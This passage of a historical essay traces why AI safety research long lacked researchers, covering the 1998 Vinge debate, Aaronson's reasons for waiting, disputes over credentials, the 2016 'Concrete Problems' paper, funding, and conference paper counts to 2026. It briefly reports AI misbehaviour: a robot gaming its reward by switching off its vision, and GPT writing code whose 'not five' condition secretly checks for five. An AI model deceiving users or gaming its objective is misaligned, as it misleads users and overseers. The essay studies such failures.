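The later surveys give both sides some support. In 2020, organisations and writings associated with LessWrong's rationalist community drew negative responses more often than others, but respondents also rated Yudkowsky's works among the influences that had helped them most. The same writing could attract some capable people and repel others. Shulman may have been right about the balance between the two, but the surveys can't confirm it because they covered people who stayed.

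### The attention of 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post received 159 million views and describes existential risk as a former "fringe obsession" that everyone was suddenly discussing. Calls by AI company chiefs for a slowdown added to the attention (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), and Time magazine covered the alarm in *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). After this, few technically able people can have missed the question entirely.

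It is unknown whether more of them have applied to work on it, because by early December no training programme or employer appeared to have published application figures for the period since the resignation. The closest evidence is from a year earlier, when 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations about applicants from its job board. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports about 181 newly discovered placements. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. It also sent more weak candidates than in 2024, though the organisations' median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. Extra publicity could similarly bring employers some good applicants and many more applications to read.

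## Why experts who knew the argument did not take it up

Some scientists knew the argument about smarter-than-human AI well and still worked on other things. Those who wrote down their reasons doubted that such machines were near, or that anyone could do anything useful about them yet, but few called them impossible. If these doubts were justified, the early groups lacked researchers partly because there was little useful work for researchers to do.

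### Thirteen replies to Vinge

In 1998 Robin Hanson organized a discussion to examine Vernor Vinge's forecast of a Singularity. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test any one claim. He invited 34 people, including himself, to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words, a limit he gives in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did so, and Vinge replied. An open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September.

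Hanson had invited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and I. J. Good, the statistician who had predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. They were the best-known AI researchers on the list, but none of them sent a comment. They may have been busy. The thirteen participants included three science-fiction writers, several transhumanists, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

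Vinge said the people he had talked to before mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind. These commenters more often objected to his claim that humans could not understand what came afterwards. Bostrom pointed out that if nothing could be known about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to steer it.

Others questioned how quickly machines would improve themselves. Max More, a leading Extropian, was sure that human-level AI would come. But he noted that human scientists had not yet made themselves much smarter, and he saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better. Even a faster mind would need money, other people's cooperation and time for experiments. Hanson observed that computers had made engineers more productive for decades without speeding up progress in chips, because the design work had grown harder too.

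During the open debate, Hanson complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted this complaint and answered that he didn't see the problem. A week later Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, asked why he could find no coherent case for explosive growth that had passed editorial review. Yudkowsky had told him that only people with technical knowledge could access the valid reasons. Hanson replied that he had enough technical knowledge, and that a technical argument would have to define terms such as "rapidly" and "short time". He had also skimmed many of Yudkowsky's web pages without finding the analysis he wanted.

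Nobody in this exchange was recruiting for safety research. Yudkowsky wrote in his own comment that programming an AI with arbitrary goals was a "hideously bad idea", and he trusted a superintelligence more than people to work out what was good. The commenters were judging a forecast, so their doubts are little evidence of what they would have thought of Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky proposed later.

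### A field that had promised too much

The field's early failures gave AI researchers a further reason to avoid the subject. The 1955 proposal that named their field covered chess, mathematical proof and creative thinking, at a time when, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes, only a handful of digital computers existed, each with at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory. Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., recalled that the pioneers had expected to succeed within five or ten years. In *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (Voss, 2006), he says that after they failed, AI became "basically a swear word" and very few people would touch AGI.

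Voss was running an AGI company, so he had an interest in blaming the neglect on old disappointments rather than sound judgement. But Douglas Lenat, a veteran AI researcher, described his colleagues similarly. In *The Voice of the Turtle*, he recalls a talk he gave at Stanford in March 2006, titled "Whatever Happened to AI?". His audience included formerly active researchers who, he joked, had grown old, reformed, given up or redefined the problem. Goertzel (2004) had already complained on SL4, in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, that not even the AI community supported the search for AGI.

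A researcher who had watched these promises fail could reasonably ignore anyone who predicted human-level AI within a few decades. Ignoring such predictions saved time, protected the researcher's reputation and had been right for fifty years. But the same habit would lead the researcher to ignore the first correct prediction. It probably also led cautious researchers to stop talking about human-level AI, which left a larger share of the discussion to enthusiasts and outsiders and made the subject look even less respectable.

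Not everyone in AI followed the rule. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher, wrote in April 2006 that on some days the technologies he worked on "scare the daylights out of me". In *What about the Singularity?* (Kuipers, 2006), he imagines his laboratory completing a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaving it switched on until noon on Monday. If it thinks a million times as fast as a person, it has

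72 hours × 1,000,000 = 72 million hours,

or about 8,200 years, to decide what to do next. Kuipers thought it would most likely go insane from boredom, and gave this as his reason for not worrying "all that much". If it found ways to educate itself instead, it might destroy humanity on purpose or by accident, or simply leave. He added that people in 2050 might laugh at the idea, as they laugh at the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, "but perhaps not".

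Kuipers believed in the danger enough to write about it, but he named nothing that a laboratory like his could do to reduce it. He did not claim that human-level AI was far away, and his reason for staying calm seems half-joking.

### Aaronson's five reasons

The fullest explanation came from Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing who had read Overcoming Bias for two years. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, was responding to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted that people would transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson shared Kurzweil's hopes and thought the Singularity was compatible with physics. He gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about it:

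1. **Easier questions come first.** Aaronson called this his most important reason. He did not work directly on P versus NP either, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Theorists facing such a question learn to look for an easier one that they would have to answer anyway. They also learn not to estimate how far away the final answer is.
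2. **Distant goals often turn out to be the wrong goals.** The further off an aim is, the more likely people are to discover an unexpected reason against it on the way. Aaronson could not say what might be wrong with uploading brains to computers, but thought that the lack of a known objection counted for less over long periods.
3. **Comparative advantage.** There was little worth saying about the Singularity, and others were already saying it well. Aaronson had nothing against a few people devoting their lives to it, just as a few should perhaps worry about asteroids. Because they did, everyone else had less need to.
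4. **The Doomsday Argument.** This argument holds that people should not expect to be living at the very start of an enormously long human history, because most humans would then be born later. After reading the rebuttals, Aaronson still took it as a check on optimism about the future.
5. **His experience of AI.** At 12 he had tried to write a program that would hold a conversation and obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He finished the user interface but got stuck on the part that had to understand the question. He later programmed football-playing robots at Cornell and studied machine learning at Berkeley. He thought the field was making exciting progress, but if forced to guess, he would put human-level AI "many more centuries or millennia" away, while allowing for surprises.

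Comparative advantage could justify a very small field even if every expert agreed about the danger. The case for one more researcher depends on how much the problem matters and how much that person would contribute to solving it. Suppose solving a safety problem is worth a million times as much as a year of quantum research, but a year's work on it has only a one in ten million chance of success. The year of quantum research is then worth ten times as much as the year of safety work.

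Yudkowsky weighed small chances differently. By Aaronson's later account, he would think it worthwhile to raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002%. If a year's work could do that, it would have a one in 100,000 chance of success, making it worth ten times as much as the quantum research in the example above. But nobody in 2008 could tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in ten million, so a calculation could not show which work was worth more.

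Aaronson also didn't say how many people would be enough, and every expert could give the same reason for leaving the work to others. In 2008 a handful of people were doing that work, and the experts who stayed away didn't have to check whether that was enough.

Three people from the Singularity movement, including Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, replied under the essay. Yudkowsky wrote that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He argued that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. Vassar found two of Aaronson's reasons hard to reconcile. If distant goals usually turn out to be wrong, people seldom reach one after centuries of steady work, but Aaronson expected people to reach AI that way. Vassar also thought the Doomsday Argument should increase concern about technologies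 that could cause extinction.

Mitchell Porter disputed the claim that there was little to work on. He argued that Yudkowsky had made some progress in turning the goal of a good Singularity into precisely stated problems. For example, if people and machines simply maximised utility functions, which score outcomes numerically, the task would be to give the first superintelligence a function that was correctly related to everyone else's. Porter admitted that human minds presumably do not fit this model so neatly, so much work remained before anyone had a precisely stated problem to solve.

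About two years later, a participant in an online discussion said that Aaronson's essay and conversations with computer scientists had given them the impression that experts considered AGI "far beyond the capacity of all present researchers". The participant thought AGI might be just fifty years away, but that without a concrete direction for research, the chance of having any effect fell by many orders of magnitude. Another reader denied that experts agreed, and pointed out that Shane Legg thought 2025 was the most likely year for AGI. The participant accepted that Legg's date, if correct, would change the priorities, but gave only about a 5% chance that mainstream science had overlooked a large probability of superhuman AI within 15 years.

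### How Aaronson came to work on AI safety

In June 2022 Aaronson announced a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. According to his home page, the leave eventually lasted two academic years.

In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson writes that his move to OpenAI began when readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on AI safety. He replied that money was not the main thing. He needed a technical question, even a small one, that somebody might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on subjects just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked whether he was serious.

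By then OpenAI had built GPT-3, which wrote text, and DALL-E 2, which made pictures, so researchers could now test ideas about safety on real systems. A mathematical theory had also begun to develop, much of it due to Paul Christiano, whom Aaronson had taught as an undergraduate at MIT. One of its ideas was to have two AIs debate so that a less capable judge could decide which was right. Aaronson saw questions in it that a theorist could work on, such as how a weak agent can verify the work of a stronger one, or how to learn safely when a single wrong query might kill you.

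In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk to students that November, Aaronson said that progress in any science requires either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory. Without either, he argued, researchers can't discover that they are wrong and may end up working on whatever their leaders consider important. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that quantum computing had a clear theory long before it had useful machines, and that deep learning had plenty of data but little theory. He said work on AI alignment had gone for decades without theory or data, though perhaps this was nobody's fault.

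Aaronson had also changed his mind about timing. Kurzweil believed that machine intelligence would come from computing power. Aaronson told the students that this had once seemed to him "the stupidest thesis I've ever heard", but that it had turned out to be far closer to the truth than most people expected.

In his later accounts, he stresses that there had been nothing useful to do and says little about his guess of centuries or millennia. The 2008 essay supports this emphasis, which might otherwise look like selective memory, because in it he ranked the need for easier questions first among his reasons. In 2022 he applied much the same test and found some easier questions.

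Respectability also mattered. The day after the announcement, Aaronson admitted that he had avoided AI risk until he could justify his interest to critics by pointing to recent advances. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the scientific mainstream. He thought that accepting this worry earlier might have meant accepting many dubious ones too. He conceded that this defence might be self-serving.

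Christiano worked on AI safety part-time during his doctorate in quantum computing, then left quantum computing and helped start OpenAI's safety group. Waiting may be sensible for an individual scientist, but it works only if others start earlier. The theory that attracted Aaronson existed because Christiano and a few others had begun before the subject was respectable.

### The comparison with nuclear physics

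Aaronson defended himself by noting that many scientists of the 1930s had also waited to see whether nuclear chain reactions were possible. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the Singularity, had compared the two fields in about 2006, when he wrote to an AGI mailing list after reading Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb.

Fox found several similarities. Science fiction had predicted both unlimited energy and the destruction of the world. Leading physicists, some of them intellectually brave, had not believed in chain reactions. Late in 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard begged colleagues to keep their results secret, and he had to look for wealthy private sponsors. Progress was slow until the chain reaction itself, which happened suddenly.

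The differences bear more directly on recruitment. Nuclear physics was the most glamorous science of its day, with Albert Einstein as its public face, and it attracted geniuses automatically. Fox thought some very intelligent people went into computing and AGI, but the field did not draw them in the way physics did. Physics also had the full support of the scientific establishment and had never gone through a cycle of excessive promises and disappointment. On the other hand, sceptics of chain reactions could say that nobody had seen one on Earth, whereas billions of human brains already proved that intelligence was possible.

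Fox's claim about geniuses was an impression, given without figures, but Aaronson's early career fits it. He told Filan that as a student he had found machine learning important but was frustrated that it did not allow clean mathematical answers to the questions he cared about. He moved to quantum computing, which did. One career can't establish a general pattern, but it suggests that gifted people may have followed better-defined problems as well as prestige. The full support that Fox describes also doesn't fit well with Szilard's search for sponsors, since the establishment's money came after physicists had something to show.

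Physicists who had waited could also switch quickly once uranium fission was discovered, because they already had the skills and instruments to study it. Waiting does little harm if there is enough time between the first convincing evidence and the danger. Richard Loosemore, replying to Fox on the list, thought the comparison missed the most important difference, which was that people had always been able to decide how to use a technology, but a superintelligence would have ideas of its own.

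### Which arguments still hold

The guess of centuries or millennia has failed. AI systems in 2026 are far beyond what Aaronson expected, and arguments that relied on a distant goal are now much weaker. The enthusiasts' dates were wrong too, since Yudkowsky's target years of 2005 and 2010 passed without a seed AI. A later forum post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, concludes that expecting no Singularity was mistaken but somewhat reasonable in the 2000s. Yudkowsky's point about ignorance has held up better than either side's dates. An expert who did not know how to build AI should have considered a wide range of dates, including some within a few decades.

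A scientist given a wide range of dates would still not have known what to work on. Having nothing useful to do was a separate objection, and it seems to have mattered more to Aaronson than how many people were already working on the problem. The field had many times more researchers in 2022 than in 2008, so if he had stayed away mainly because others were doing the work, he would have had more reason to stay away by 2022. He joined because he could see problems to work on, and anyone who can run experiments on a language model now has problems to work on too.

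It is harder to judge whether the work really was premature in the early 2000s. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that AI safety had almost no promising directions, which might mean that two decades of early effort had achieved little. But according to Aaronson, Yudkowsky also blamed humanity's situation on people's failure to heed his warnings. The few researchers working on the problem may have made little progress because it was too early for anyone to do so, or because there were so few of them. Nobody tried a larger effort, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right. In either case, a doctoral student who started in 2001 would have had no system like GPT-3 to experiment on.

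In 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised Hanson's complaint about vague terms again, objecting in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that nobody knows what "Singularity" means. This vagueness is no longer much of a reason to avoid safety research, because a researcher can test whether a model deceives its users without deciding what counts as a Singularity.

More and Hanson's doubts about a sudden jump have become an argument for doing AI safety research. Aaronson told Filan that if harmless-looking AI could turn overnight into a system that could outwit everyone, he would agree with Yudkowsky that the problem looked hopeless. But he expected machines to deceive people badly before they learned to do it well. As an example, he described how GPT responded to a request for a sorting program that would secretly treat the number five differently. It wrote code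 with a condition called "not five" that actually checked for five. Researchers can study such clumsy failures if dangerous abilities don't arrive all at once. Whether they will was still an open question in February 2026, when Aaronson (2026) hosted a talk in Austin by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

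## Academic careers and the lack of recognised problems

For most scientists, working on a question for a living means a university career, which depends at every stage on the judgement of other specialists. A doctoral student needs a supervisor who thinks the topic is worth several years of work. Anonymous reviewers then decide which of the researcher's papers a journal or conference accepts, and committees of scientists decide who gets grants. After about six years, a junior professor's university decides whether to award tenure, a permanent post, based mainly on those papers and grants.

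Research on Friendly AI could do little for an academic career in 2002. The field had no journal of its own, and reviewers elsewhere had no agreed problem to judge a paper against. Nobody could experiment on a seed AI because none existed. Yudkowsky's main theoretical paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, was a chapter for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. Until the book came out in 2007, readers had only an online preprint. A junior academic who waited that long for one publication would probably have lost their job.

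### Whether Yudkowsky should get a degree

On 7 November 2002, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians list to help him find money for his research post, which Brian Atkins could no longer fund. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) expected little from large foundations, partly because he thought their committee members were afraid of looking foolish to each other.

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, replied about nine hours later. He suggested that Yudkowsky list his accomplishments of the past year or two, compare them with his goals and set new goals for the next 12 to 24 months, since funders would want to see this. He also repeated advice that Yudkowsky had already rejected, to get a university degree. Finney regretted that credentials often counted for more than good ideas, but thought a degree would make Yudkowsky more credible and money easier to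 find. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had needed to get one too.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, answered that Drexler was one of his main reasons for not getting a degree. Drexler had "played by all the rules", earning a doctorate and setting out his calculations in *Nanosystems*. People who had made fun of nanotechnology without giving any numbers went on doing so, though perhaps one or two critics who had asked for a degree changed their minds. Yudkowsky concluded that scientists will accept an unwelcome theory once experiments support it, but that until then a Nobel Prize and a verbal dismissal outweigh any amount of mathematics. He was thinking of the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who rejected Drexler's machines.

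Drexler's later dispute with Smalley, which they argued in print in 2003 without either giving way, fits this account. Finney had said that a degree would help with funding, not that it would win over leading opponents, and a nervous foundation committee is easier to reassure than an opponent like Smalley.

Yudkowsky also objected that a doctorate would take four or eight years, after which sceptics would call him "just another guy with a Ph.D." Finney had never found 2008 a credible date for the Singularity. Yudkowsky asked whether he could have "those six years back" if it became clear in 2008 that tremendous computing power would arrive by 2010 and people needed a complete theory of Friendly AI at once.

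No such emergency came. If he had enrolled in 2003, even eight years of study would have ended in 2011, before the rapid progress in machine learning of the following decade. But studying would have taken time from the essays he began in 2006, which brought people into the field, so forgoing it may not have been a bad choice for him. Forgoing study was worse advice for others. A gifted student who expected the Singularity by 2010 had the same reason to skip a doctorate, and most of the people who later made AI safety respectable had academic training.

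Yudkowsky thought AI academics would be even harder to persuade than chemists. He wrote that the field's leading figures had risen by winning "word-fights" and not by listening to evidence. He saw some chance of interesting evolutionary psychologists and neuroscientists in his theory, but put his chance with AI academics at "effectively zero" until he could show them a working general AI. He thought the institute could recruit someone with a doctorate if one ever proved useful.

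Brett Paatsch, another subscriber, made a similar suggestion. He said that the first person to read a funding proposal often doesn't understand it and looks for qualifications, so Yudkowsky should bring somebody who had them. Paatsch knew of a person who funded young researchers in Australia and was interested in AI, but he first wanted to know whether Yudkowsky could defend 2008, or even 2018, to an intelligent sceptic.

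### Sandberg's objection

Yudkowsky had also written that people who read his paper would either "get it" or not, whoever the author was. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist in Stockholm who later worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. He argued that hardly anyone writes that clearly, and that Einstein had not. Readers understand a paper partly through its context, such as whom it cites and what terms and models it uses, and a paper that stands alone has to convince them without that help.

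Sandberg feared that Yudkowsky would end up like the physicist Stephen Wolfram, working for decades in relative isolation on papers that the mainstream ignored, and would one day read in the newspaper that somebody else had turned the same idea into a funded research field with "lots of helpful smart postdocs".

Yudkowsky replied that he worried about failing to build an AI, or somebody else building an unFriendly one first, and not about being left out of the history books. He needed enough people to help him build it, whatever share of the field they made up. He was considering a paper for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, but it would take a couple of months, and arguing endlessly about the basics would keep him from advanced topics.

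Sandberg traced the dispute to an older disagreement about how hard it was to make a seed AI. If one small, skilled group could do it, Yudkowsky had little need of academics. Sandberg believed it was a messy problem that would benefit from many groups working on it. Convincing even a small part of the scientific community would then bring in a great deal of brainpower and perhaps real funding. He also denied that scientists always wait for experiments, noting that neuroscientists had become interested in several ideas on little evidence and dropped those that came to nothing. He liked *Levels of Organization* because it showed how its theory related to other people's work. He added that nobody had to be at a university to join the debate.

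Sandberg was right about the size of the task. Building the general-purpose AI systems of the 2020s took thousands of researchers and drew on decades of published work.

Rafal Smigrodzki proposed a middle course, which John Grigg later reposted to the list as the wise advice Yudkowsky had needed. Smigrodzki did not think a PhD would help. He recommended that Yudkowsky write a detailed research outline, like a grant proposal, with small goals and a timetable. Each goal Yudkowsky reached would be experimental evidence for funders and for himself. Smigrodzki also advised him to publish all his code, so that volunteers could contribute and enthusiasts could try small programs. Sandberg added that working in the open would build trust among people worried about the project.

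This advice came closer to what later worked than any other Yudkowsky received. But by his own account, he soon decided he was not ready to write code, which left him with little to demonstrate.

### Borrowed credentials and missing research

The institute eventually made Goertzel, who had a doctorate, its director of research because critics had objected to Yudkowsky's lack of credentials. Others had wanted it to develop software, so it backed OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Yudkowsky later wrote that appointing Goertzel had changed little. In his experience, whenever the institute did what critics said would make it more credible, they were no more impressed. He thought only association with famous people had helped, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who gave money, and Ray Kurzweil, who joined the board.

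Goertzel's appointment was a poor test of what a degree could do. He was known for trying to build AGI, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about its dangers. His doctorate also gave outside researchers no new work on Friendly AI to read. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2002 that critics who got the credential they asked for would find another complaint. This seems to have happened, but the new complaint may have been more serious than the lack of a credential.

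In 2011, Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, invited questions from LessWrong users. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a user called quartz wrote that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said that building Friendly AI mostly required a rigorous understanding of AGI. Quartz argued that, if this was true, AI researchers should have been able to recognise good work on Friendly AI, and that they had not.

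Carl Shulman of the institute named some exceptions. The philosopher David Chalmers had called its work on decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that nobody had communicated it better to academics. Another philosopher had cited *Creating Friendly AI* as an inspiration for a dissertation. Shulman accepted that such people were a minority and that the institute had no PhDs on its staff. He blamed recruiting problems and Yudkowsky's reluctance to release work that might help someone build AGI. Some talented students had started doctorates in AI, but the institute did not yet have much of a research programme for them to join.

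Muehlhauser (2011) said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that this had once been his largest concern. In March 2011 he had urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals, so that donors would take it more seriously and other researchers could understand its problems. A month later he changed his mind. He said, "We're not trying to get tenure," and noted that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and Bostrom's preprints than read the journals. He also objected that publication took four months to two years, that reviewers disliked work that sounded weird, and that authors spent dozens of hours on small changes after the ideas were finished.

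Muehlhauser preferred the example of the mathematician Tim Gowers, who had posted an unsolved problem on his blog in 2009. In 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers was confident they had solved it. Muehlhauser thought LessWrong's discussions of decision theory had made progress in a similar way. But Gowers had started with a precisely stated problem, and several commenters were professional mathematicians who could judge whether a step was sound.

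Another user asked what the institute would tell Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to do if he offered to work full-time for free. Muehlhauser listed several questions, including how an agent can make optimal decisions when it can edit its own source code and how an AI can keep the same goals while its picture of the world changes. A reader called multifoliaterose thought such questions were far too vague for even the best researchers to make progress on.

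Muehlhauser cited three recent papers as progress on one of these problems. He agreed that the institute should explain the problems in full technical detail. Doing so might have attracted more researchers, but the institute had too few researchers and too little money to do it. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers still needed to be written.

Muehlhauser's reasons for avoiding journals made sense for an institute that could pay its own staff, but they didn't help a doctoral student who would need publications to get the next job.

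### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper on safety problems for machine learning researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems and called them "ready for experimentation today". Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a podcast that he had found useful earlier work, but it was scattered across largely unrelated parts of the literature (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He had also found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but wanted to concentrate on systems that people were already building or would probably build within a few years.

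Machine-learning researchers train a system to score well on an objective function, a numerical measure of how well it does its task. Amodei and colleagues sorted the problems by where things go wrong and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | Example | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker | The objective is wrong |
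| Avoiding reward hacking | Rewarded for finding no mess, it switches off its vision | The objective is wrong |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every object, so it throws away somebody's phone | The objective is right but costly to check |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | The robot is still learning |
| Robustness to distributional shift | It uses methods learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Training did not cover the new setting |

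The section on side effects shows what a researcher could do with such a problem. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so a designer might penalise all change. If s₀ is the state of the room at the start and sᵢ is its state now, the penalty could be the distance between them:

d(sᵢ, s₀).

This robot would spare the vase, but it would also try to stop people from moving the chairs, because that changes the room too. A better penalty is based on the difference between the future the robot is bringing about and the one that would follow if it stood still, so it counts only the changes the robot causes. But standing still may not be safe if the robot is holding a heavy box. The designer must also decide how to measure the difference, since a spinning fan can count as either constant or always changing.

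A student can work on each difficulty by proposing a better penalty, testing it in a simulation and comparing it with the previous one.

A robot that breaks a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases has the same fault as the superintelligence with a badly chosen goal that Bostrom had already described. Amodei and colleagues thought that starting from such extreme cases could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called most of the previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues used the terms of machine learning and reviewed related work, which gave readers the context that Sandberg had recommended in 2002.

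Chris Olah, one of the two lead authors, had no university degree, but he worked at Google Brain, a leading AI laboratory, which gave readers another reason to take him seriously. Newcomers did need credibility, as Finney said, but they could get it in other ways than by earning a degree.

Other researchers built on the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, turned several of the problems into small simulated worlds. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the reward they could see but failed the tests of whether that reward captured what the designer wanted. This was expected, because neither had any mechanism for dealing with such problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the 2016 list a "landmark paper" and pointed to a method that avoided side effects to some degree. Reviewers could now judge new work against named problems and shared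 tests.

### Grants and university centres

Grants for academics came slightly earlier. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk then gave $10 million, citing the researchers' agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that nearly 300 teams applied and 37 were to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy over up to three years. The average grant was less than $200,000, perhaps enough for one doctoral student or junior researcher.

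Who won the grants may have mattered more than the sums. The winners included the president and a past president of the main American association for AI research, as well as the president of the field's main international conference. Joining a subject that such people were working on was less risky for a junior academic. Some of the projects dealt with the economic effects of AI or with autonomous weapons rather than with smarter-than-human AI. Open Philanthropy considered the call for proposals an important step for a new field.

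Universities also set up centres. One award from the same programme went to Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015).

Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It hoped to establish AI safety as a field and make the subject easier for researchers to learn and work on. The centre's leader was Stuart Russell, best known for co-writing the standard AI textbook (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). Russell could supervise doctorates, which the Singularity Institute could not offer. MIRI, the institute's successor, was also moving closer to universities. When Nate Soares took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, he expected the biggest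 change to be more engagement with the academic mainstream.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 study classified all 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019.

| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
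| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. AI safety here meant risks from the most advanced systems and from AI that pursues the wrong goals.

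The boundaries between these classes are vague. A 2019 paper on distributional shift, one of the five concrete problems, might have been counted under reliability, so the count of nine probably understates the influence of the 2016 list. In later years, authors may have mentioned safety in their abstracts because it had become fashionable. The study does not measure how much a paper reduces the risk of catastrophe, and it leaves out blog posts, workshop papers and preprints, where much safety research appears. But these limitations are unlikely to explain a 25-fold rise in the share.

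Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety groups. In the study's full-text search, links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders appeared in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 available from 2026 (16%). The search missed some links, perhaps one in ten. Even so, Sandberg's prediction of how much work other scientists might contribute has held up well.

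These scientists worked on some subjects much more than others. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability and 457 are about training models to behave well, while only 34 are about scheming and deception. Another 27 are about the mathematical theory of ideal agents, the subject closest to the questions on Muehlhauser's list. In 2011, quartz hoped to own a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years. Those 15 years have passed, and most academics have chosen other subjects.

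Many safety researchers still avoid academic publishing, for reasons much like Muehlhauser's. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Universities also can't afford to train the largest models, and federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment work. But language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. These newcomers lack the context that Sandberg thought a research community provides.

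### Better problems, working systems or money

Better problems were not enough to win wide acceptance. In 2019, three years after the 2016 list was published, the classifier found nine safety papers among those the conferences accepted. Even if it missed four out of every five, safety papers made up less than 2% of accepted papers that year.

Money had also been available since 2015 without producing many conference papers by 2019. It may have mattered most at the start, when there were few safety papers and a larger share of them had links to safety organisations or funders. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, far more than any other charitable funder but only about 5% of the total. This figure leaves out the indirect effects of its grants, such as training students at Russell's centre who later found other support.

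The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers went from 101 to 370 while the total number of accepted papers grew by about a third. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers could soon test capable language models cheaply, by paying a company for access or downloading a free model. The timing suggests that access to working systems contributed most to the growth in safety research. But ChatGPT also brought publicity, students and more money, and we can't tell from the paper counts how much each of these mattered.

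Yudkowsky was therefore partly right in 2002. AI academics took up safety in large numbers only when they had systems to experiment on. But he was wrong to think the evidence had to come from a working general AI. Russell, Amodei and the grant winners of 2015 began working on safety when the most impressive systems could classify images or play games. By the time ChatGPT appeared, a student who wanted to study safety could find published problems to start from and a few professors to supervise the work.

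## Pay, funding and the demands of other jobs

A programmer needed an income to work on a seed AI, though not a university post. In the early 2000s the Singularity groups could pay very few people, and most people who might have joined had other jobs. Ben Goertzel explained the difficulty in February 2002, when he appealed for recruits on SL4. He had already run a well-funded AI company and was then running another project with almost no money.

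### Webmind and the internet boom

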